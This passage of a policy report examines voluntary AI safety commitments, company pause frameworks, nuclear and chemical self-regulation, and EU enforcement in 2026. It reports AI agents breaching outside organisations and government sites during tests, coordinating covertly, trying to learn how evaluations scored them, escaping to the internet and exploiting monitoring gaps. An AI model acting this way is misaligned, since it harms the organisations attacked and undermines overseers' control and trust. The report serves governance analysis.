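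Clayton soon went further, saying on television that Americans wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk (2026) reported that the force was considering compulsory incident reports. He cited Anthropic as an example, whose agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. The government told the company to help the affected organisations patch their systems and to stop it happening again.

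The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the force met the signatories. SpaceX attended in place of xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates from the White House's statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

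The promise to hire an auditor by a set date is more precise than any in the 2023 commitments. A journalist can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is, but it will be much harder to find out whether the auditor saw enough of the model to judge it.

### Are such promises worth having?

The best argument for these promises is speed. The accord came out of a single meeting, and the companies had deadlines nine weeks later. Congress had several bipartisan bills before it that would require audits, incident reports and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law when Tam surveyed them in late November in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

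Supporters also point to flexibility and the companies' technical knowledge, since a regulation that specifies each safeguard could soon be out of date. The Mondaq analysis argues for the same reason that rules should require effective controls and independent testing but leave the details open. A statute could do that just as well, so the argument supports broad rules more than voluntary ones.

A promise can also lead to a law. The accord states that it may make sense to turn its steps into laws or regulations "over time", and Crowell & Moring find many of its principles in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress. But companies that help to write the promise may also help to write a weak law. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could prevent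 stronger rules later.

Critics mainly complain that companies face no consequences for breaking their commitments. Senator Bernie Sanders said the June order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Wang and colleagues add that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. Their scores are some evidence for this worry, since 16 companies got credit for signing but the public could confirm only about half of what they had promised.

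A promise checked by an auditor may help prevent harms that a company would want to avoid anyway, because the auditor can find mistakes that the company missed. Such a promise is much weaker when safety would require the company to give up a product. The accord does not specify what the board committee must do if an auditor reports a serious problem shortly before a launch, and it does not require the company to stop training the model or keep it off the market.

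## Company promises to stop, and what happened in 2026

Unlike the White House accord, the companies' own safety frameworks set, or once set, a point at which work must stop. Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models, and OpenAI has a rule for halting development. In the summer of 2026, after both companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, both companies stopped some of their work, though mostly not for the reasons their frameworks gave.

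### How a safety framework works

A safety framework has four parts: a capability threshold, a test for it, a safeguard that the threshold requires, and a promise about what happens if the safeguard is missing. The Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic (2023) adopted in September 2023 had all four. It covered catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

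Anthropic modelled its thresholds, called AI Safety Levels, on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. It would also reach level 3 if it succeeded half the time on tests for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

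Anthropic would test for the next level every three months, and whenever a model's "effective compute" (which counts improvements in training methods as well as extra computation) had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning when a model had about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. Since effective compute could grow by only a factor of four between tests, a model should not pass the threshold unnoticed.

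Level 3 required two sets of safeguards. Before training a model beyond the threshold, Anthropic had to secure the weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. Before Anthropic could deploy the model, leading experts had to attack it at length and fail to get significant help causing a catastrophe.

Anthropic promised to pause training and check the result if a test gave a warning before the security measures were ready. It would resume training only once the measures were in place or the warning proved to be a false alarm. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

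### The wording of the promise

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" or delay new models whenever safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called this perhaps the policy's most notable feature. A footnote added that, to avoid a race to the bottom, Anthropic would not use the dangers of other companies' language models to excuse its own. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as one in which a rogue state was on course to cause a global catastrophe, when Anthropic might substantially loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

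OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself writes.

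OpenAI also made its requirements depend partly on its rivals. When it introduced this version, OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that this had happened, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. These conditions are real limits, but safeguards can be more protective than a rival's and still be inadequate.

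Anthropic's own promise to stop lasted until February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demanding safeguards are now in the second group, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said it had found it hard to tell when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. The company also said that governments had moved slowly, that the US government had begun to give more weight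 to competitiveness, and that some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. A RAND report on protecting model weights had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

The policy gives another reason. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

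Anthropic retained two conditional promises to delay. Both cover "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument about their own, it will delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when a close rival has weak safeguards or safeguards that Anthropic cannot judge.

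The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic think it broke its commitments. The critics have the stronger case, because the first policy was meant to hold even if other companies were reckless, and Anthropic withdrew the pledge because they might be. In Anthropic's defence, the 2023 policy included a procedure for changing it, which required the board's approval, and the company announced the change before the higher levels applied.

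### Why each company races

Anthropic's problem resembles the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose companies A and B compete for a market worth 100 billion dollars, and each can pause until its safeguards are ready or race ahead. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one races, it takes 90 billion and its rival gets 10 billion. Each company that races also creates a risk of disaster, with an expected cost of 20 billion to A and 20 billion to B. The table shows the results of these invented numbers in billions of dollars, with A's result first.

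| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 50, 50 | −10, 70 |
| **A races** | 70, −10 | 10, 10 |

If B pauses, A gets 70 by racing and 50 by pausing. If B races, A gets 10 by racing and loses 10 by pausing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. They both race and get 10 each, although they would have gotten 50 each if both had paused.

A company that races gains 40 in market share and expects to lose 20 from the risk. It would stop alone only if its own expected loss were more than 40. The calculation leaves out harm to anyone other than the two companies.

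Now suppose a law fines any company 30 billion for racing. If B pauses, A gets 40 by racing, less than the 50 it gets by pausing as well. If B races, A loses 20 by racing and only 10 by pausing. Each company therefore does better by pausing, whatever the other does. A voluntary agreement has no such fine, so each company still has a reason to break it.

The fine works only if someone can detect the racing. If the regulator catches one racing company in three, the expected fine is 10 billion. A company that races alone then gets 60 billion, and both companies race again. The regulator could make up for the missed cases with a fine above 60 billion, but only if the companies could pay it.

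The table supports only part of Anthropic's argument. It shows why a company would lose a lot by pausing alone, but in the table a lone pause still halves the risk of disaster. Anthropic's claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe needs the further assumption that the company's presence at the frontier makes other developers more careful or produces safety research that nobody else would do. That may be true of Anthropic, but any developer can make the same claim about itself, and outsiders would find it hard to check.

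### The incidents of summer 2026

In early July, OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to be isolated but had begun exchanging messages on an improvised message board. OpenAI later said that their activity had caused an outage in an internal system by 4 July. The security team opened an incident the next day and rebuilt the system, which also wiped the board. The evaluations then resumed.

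Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. According to Fortune (2026), the agents had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

OpenAI let two outside groups examine its internal records of the attack, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes. They were METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly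 to learn how the evaluation scored them.

OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their reports on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The outage had come a week before the attack.

Anthropic took longer to disclose its incidents. On 30 July it reported that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

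In late September the public learned that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). By late October, OpenAI had reviewed its agents' past activity and notified more than 100 organisations as a result, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Hugging Face had detected its intruders itself, but organisations that had noticed nothing depended on OpenAI to search its own records and report what it found.

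### The pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic made these decisions themselves:

| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks in summer, announced 18 August | The attack on Hugging Face | Some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models meant for release | Over when OpenAI announced it |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Signs that its coming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Astra work that did not meet stricter controls, and the largest planned reinforcement learning run | The large run restarted on 28 August under new requirements, but some smaller runs stayed on hold |
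| Anthropic, several weeks, reported 31 August | Reported a month after it disclosed the three breaches | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI, late September | A research model gained limited internet access | Other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any running of them with tools | Training resumed on 1 October, which OpenAI disclosed on 23 October |

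Anthropic described its pause in its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The Astra slowdown is the only stop in the table that clearly resulted from a capability threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging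 Face. A White House official said that OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily.

However, the framework used the word "halt" for Critical models, and OpenAI continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical. It confirmed this on 1 September and began rolling Astra out to selected customers two days later, reserving the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI, which was already interpreting the framework it had to obey, was meanwhile rewriting it too.

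Still, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes great cost and delay to the company's research from the pauses. OpenAI held up its largest planned training run for about three weeks, though no law required it to. According to the payoff table, a company should not make that choice alone. OpenAI also slowed Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 because of its own tests, before either model was known to have done any damage. These decisions are evidence against the claim that companies never give up anything for safety.

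The other stops came later than they should have. After a warning on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the system and continued the evaluations. It paused training only after its agents had attacked another company. In September it paused after a model had reached the internet. OpenAI itself then decided what counted as a sufficient repair. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and restarted training three weeks before it told the public.

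All the pauses with known dates were also short. A delay of two or three weeks does relatively little harm to a leading company, so it is weak evidence that the company would accept a pause like the one Anthropic promised in 2023, which could have lasted as long as it took to invent a safeguard. These companies have shown that they will stop briefly to fix a known fault. None has had to choose between an open-ended stop and losing its place to a rival, and Anthropic's revised policy no longer promises to stop in that situation.

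### What external evaluators can see

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding external evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. The pauses had shown that outsiders mostly relied on the company's voluntary disclosures to learn what had happened, and embedded evaluators could help with that problem.

METR and Redwood have already shown that outsiders can find weaknesses in a company's internal systems. On 22 October they reported that their pilot review of OpenAI's systems earlier in the year had found several new ones. Agents could have used one of these to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times noted that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, so the public has only OpenAI's word for them.

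Anthropic's policy offers a more formal review. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and can send an external reviewer a version with almost nothing removed. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and is to publish comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with the company's conclusions or with what it withheld from the public. But the policy guarantees the reviewer only Anthropic's own account of its models and some time for follow-up questions, which makes missing facts harder to spot than bad arguments.

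Version 3.0 also requires the review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge the risk. In February, Anthropic said none of its models needed a review yet. Two months later, it gave the power to request reviews and approve the reviewer to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors. OpenAI's framework gives the company more discretion. It provides for outside testing when OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and when such testing is "available and feasible".

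Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on the investigation too.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang warned that colleagues would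 now be afraid to raise concerns. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three urged the company to keep working with outside researchers.

OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, and that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to external evaluators.

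Most of the outside commentators thezvi followed believed the researchers, but neither side's public statements settle the matter. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who leaks confidential material, and it may be unable to describe the material without disclosing it. It could also give the same explanation if it wanted to get rid of a critic.

The dispute matters for embedded evaluators whichever account is right. METR can ask for a record only if it knows the record exists, and it will often learn that from a company employee. Anthropic promises in its policy to protect staff who report breaches of it, and OpenAI's policy lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations. Neither provision specifies exactly what an employee may say to an evaluator. Terms agreed in writing before the evaluator arrives would protect staff who follow them and give the company a clear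 case against anyone who does not.

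## Industry self-regulation in nuclear power and chemicals

METR and Redwood could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show them. American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and have given it much deeper access. Chemical companies responded to the Bhopal disaster of 1984 with a looser programme called Responsible Care. Nuclear plants became much more reliable, while chemical companies in the programme cut toxic emissions no faster than companies outside it. Some researchers now want AI developers to build something like INPO.

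### Inspection by people who run reactors

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The industry's leaders formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within six months, according to a talk by a former nuclear executive (Wallace 2011, *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*). Utilities later canceled about 100 planned plants, though the accident had happened at only one. *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book by Rees based on well over a hundred interviews, describes the industry's earlier safety practices as appalling and INPO as a powerful force for change. The title refers to the owners' sense that an accident at any plant could ruin them all.

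Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reported that INPO inspected 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years. The inspectors include staff on loan from other utilities, who know from their own work how a plant should run. They judge the plant against standards the industry wrote together, give it a numerical grade and discuss the findings with the utility's chief executive.

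INPO keeps the grades from the public, but at a closed session every year it shows chief executives a ranking of all the plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) quotes Ho Nieh, chair of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

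A bad inspection can also cost a utility money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly, sells policies only to INPO members and uses the inspections when it sets premiums, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper and works for an AI insurer, thinks the joint ownership matters. An ordinary insurance company already covered the plants' liability to the public in 1979, but that did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island.

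If pressure from other utilities fails, the NRC can revoke a plant's licence. Trout recounts a case from Rees's book in which INPO got the two top executives of a plant's owner fired by passing damaging information about the owner to the NRC.

James Ellis, a former head of INPO, reported in a 2015 talk that the typical American reactor could deliver about 91% of its maximum output in each year from 2007 to 2014 (Ellis, 2015, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*). He summed up the longer record as "63/92, 7/0, 1/6th", without labels. The first pair is probably the same measure of output, in per cent, before and after the reforms. The second may be the number of automatic emergency shutdowns per reactor each year.

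It is hard to tell how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every utility joined, so there is no group of non-members to compare them with, and federal regulation also became stricter after the accident. Utilities had their own reasons to improve, since one simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to an INPO executive whom Camacho interviewed. The same article cites 1998 modelling by MIT researchers, who found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

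### Responsible Care

The accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In American polls, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association adopted the Responsible Care programme and required all its members, about 180 companies, to take part.

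The programme had six codes with more than 100 practices between them. These covered what companies had to organise, without setting targets for results. One code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, with no required outside check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

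These details come from King and Lenox's 2000 study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, which tested whether the programme worked. They used a federal register of toxic emissions covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of those companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. For each plant, they added up the emissions of 246 chemicals, giving more weight to the more toxic ones, and compared the total with the amount expected from a plant of that size in that line of business.

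Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members by this measure. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during those years. They therefore warned against concluding that Responsible Care worsened its members' performance, though they found no sign that it helped.

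King and Lenox also compared total emissions before and after the programme began. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 among members. Non-members may have tried harder because the programme drew critics' attention to them, while members could point to their membership as cover, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen".

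Companies choose whether to join voluntary programmes, which makes it difficult to compare members with non-members. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, using statistical methods designed to correct for that choice. Reviewing the debate, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite this study and King and Lenox's work as evidence that voluntary programmes can be counterproductive. Other researchers have found that some voluntary programmes reduce pollution.

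Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents. Between 1988 and 2001, membership appears to have prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, depending on the statistical method. This may be because a company pays for accident damage to its own plant, while its neighbours bear much of the harm from its emissions.

By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The results above describe the programme without those outside checks. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective programmes generally have impartial evaluation, often by third parties, and an outside threat that disciplines members. The argument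 rests on comparing programmes that differ in many ways, so it is weaker evidence for certification than a measured improvement in Responsible Care would be.

### Shared fate is not enough

In both nuclear power and chemicals, companies had a shared industry reputation to protect, so this can't explain why self-regulation had different results in the two industries. A shared reputation gives each company a reason to want the others to be careful, but a much weaker reason to be careful itself.

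Suppose 26 utilities would each lose a billion dollars in business if any of them had a serious accident. One of them could spend 50 million dollars a year to reduce its own chance of an accident that year by one percentage point. This precaution would save that utility only an expected 10 million dollars a year, so it doesn't take it. But the precaution would save all 26 utilities a total of 260 million dollars a year, so the other 25 have good reason to inspect the careless one and threaten it with a penalty. A certain penalty of more than 40 million dollars a year would make the precaution worth its cost to that utility.

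Trout notes that in 1975 Congress required nuclear plant owners to contribute to the costs of one another's major accidents. Even so, the owners did not set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) until 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident.

The evidence best supports outside checking and a credible sanction as the reasons for INPO's success. Its inspectors could find a bad plant, and the NRC would act on what they found. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. Responsible Care had neither outside checking nor a credible sanction, and it attracted heavier polluters who then did not improve faster than anyone else. Having a regulator is not enough, because chemical plants had one too, the Environmental Protection Agency, which collected the emissions data for the study.

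INPO also had fewer members, ranked them privately, was linked to insurance and served an industry with little competition. How much each of these differences mattered is conjecture, because there are only two industries to compare. King and Lenox offer even the explanation based on sanctions as a hypothesis.

INPO is now having trouble recruiting newcomers. Camacho reports that by April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. The others would also suffer if an accident turned the public against nuclear power, but most have never run a reactor and see INPO as another cost. The NRC also plans to cut inspections, which Nieh justifies by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Cutting them seems risky if INPO works partly because utilities fear the NRC.

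### Could AI developers build an INPO?

Frontier AI has few leading developers. Six companies signed the White House accord, compared with the 26 utilities in INPO and the roughly 180 companies in the chemical association. The developers also seem to share a reputation, since the accord followed break-ins by agents from two developers but covered all six companies.

Trout argues that a disaster at one developer could set back the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, so developers should start policing one another before it happens. He adds that they would have reason to do this even if they all cared only about the public, because any of them could mistake a dangerous model for a safe one. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe and releasing it. The chance that at least one does so is about 23%, and with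 ten developers it rises to about 40%. Sharing what they know could prevent some of these mistakes.

AI developers already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its three mandates are to identify good practices and support standards, to advance research, and to help companies share information with governments, academics and the public. None of these mandates lets it inspect, grade or punish its members. Trout thinks the Forum has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

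Trout proposes that Congress require the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes and encourage them to form a jointly owned insurer, which would inspect its members and fund safety research. The law could also protect developers from antitrust claims when they agree on safety practices. Existing AI insurance covers only small and medium accidents. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), suggests that peer pressure, fragile public trust and a constant threat of regulation, which helped the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) succeed, could also work on AI developers. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) also draws on nuclear power and aviation to argue that industry bodies can reduce AI risks.

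Ellis, who ran INPO, was less hopeful about copying it, and gave a talk on why it works and why others can't replicate it. He pointed out that utilities serve separate regions and compete little, use essentially the same technology, and have no secrets to protect from one another. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and guard their training methods. An inspection team on INPO's model would bring a rival's engineers into a developer's offices. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute over what they had told outsiders, which suggests that developers would find it hard to agree on what such a team may see.

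Competition also makes safety more expensive for an AI developer than for a utility. A utility that shuts a reactor for repairs doesn't lose its customers to the utility in the next state, but an AI developer that pauses alone could suffer the losses shown in the payoff table above. A RAND report on AI security likewise found that competitive pressure gives reason to doubt that self-regulation is adequate.

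Inspectors also need to know what to look for. INPO could compare a plant with others of similar design, but the science of testing AI models for dangerous capabilities was about a year old in 2025, according to Trout. An AI industry body might therefore grade whatever is easiest to count. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the official American inquiry into the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes BP doing something similar before the spill. The company reported that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. But it had paid more attention to individual workers' injuries than to the risk of an explosion, and in 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people.

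The inquiry recommended that the oil industry set up its own safety body, in addition to stronger government oversight. A similar body for AI would have less government power to back it up in the United States, because developers there don't need a licence that a regulator could revoke. However, the administration has already made Anthropic suspend access to one model.

A modest version of INPO looks achievable despite these obstacles. Developers already know a good deal about how to guard model weights, isolate agents during tests and report incidents, and rivals could check these practices without seeing every training method. Such a body might have been useful before the break-ins of 2026.

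Loss of control is a much harder problem for an industry body. INPO helps utilities run reactors that the NRC has already licensed, and it doesn't decide whether a new type of reactor is safe enough to build. Under self-regulation, AI developers would have to decide whether their own next models are safe enough to build, while competing to build them first.

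## Laws already in force for frontier developers: the EU, the US states and liability

By December 2026, the largest AI developers had legal duties under the European Union's AI Act and a California statute, and New York and Illinois had passed similar laws. Older law on negligence, defective products and computer crime also applies. Unlike nuclear utilities, AI developers don't need a licence.

### What the EU bans and what it only regulates

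The AI Act bans only certain uses of AI. Article 5 forbids selling or using AI for social scoring, for example, or for predicting from people's profiles alone that they will commit crimes. It also forbids systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions and, except for health and safety purposes, systems that read emotions at work or school. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, an essay on how to draft a ban on artificial general intelligence, lists all the Article 5 bans.

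Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, including "nudification" apps, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that violations carry fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission, the EU's executive, used a separate law on online platforms to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps off their services.

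The lawyer's essay points out that Article 5 lets a company build a forbidden system as long as it keeps the system in-house. Offering a nudification app for sale is itself a breach, so an authority can act before anyone is harmed, and the essay overstates its case when it argues that the bans take effect only after someone has suffered harm. A ban suits these apps because an inspector can see what they do and society loses little by giving them up. Article 5 does not forbid training a model that might escape its developer's control.

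The Act instead imposes duties on providers of such models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, have further duties. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. These providers must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* includes loss of control among the risks, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents. Providers must also monitor the model once it is on the market, report serious incidents and have outside experts test the model.

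A provider can do all this and release the model without anyone's approval. The Act relies on the Commission to step in if the provider got it wrong.

### The Commission's first four months

The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, gain access to a model to evaluate it, and require the developer to reduce a risk (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can evaluate a model before release (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In extreme cases, a spokesman said on 11 September, the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

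The power to keep a model off the market is a bigger threat than the fine. In the payoff table above, each company gained 20 billion dollars by racing, whatever its rival did. A company with an annual turnover of 50 billion would face a maximum fine of 1.5 billion and would still race, but the prospect of losing its European customers might deter it.

So far the Commission has only asked for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. More than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data had to provide them and describe how they comply with EU copyright rules. Developers of the most advanced models got questions about security, outside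 evaluation and monitoring. Under Article 91, an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can itself lead to a fine.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's break-ins. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, found the documents insufficient. On 9 October, the Commission's panel of scientific advisers held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

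The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions on 6 November. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* lists some of them: how many incidents there had been, which took place in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

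In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing their answers. The Garante, by comparison, stopped ChatGPT in Italy ten days after the leak. Its task was simpler, because anyone could see that the service was running and that OpenAI had published no proper notice.

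### Why the AI Act may not cover the breaches

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The agents broke into other companies' computers during tests, and Constantin reports that lawyers therefore think the Act does not cover the incidents.

The Commission has some good answers, because the exemption's wording excludes models already on sale and testing in real-world conditions. An agent that attacks Hugging Face's servers has left the laboratory, but its developer didn't intend that, so a court would have to decide whether the attack counts as real-world testing. Bloomberg's sources suggest another approach, treating the break-ins as evidence that the developers had assessed their risks badly. If the lawyers are right, the Act's duties begin too late for a model that becomes dangerous during training.

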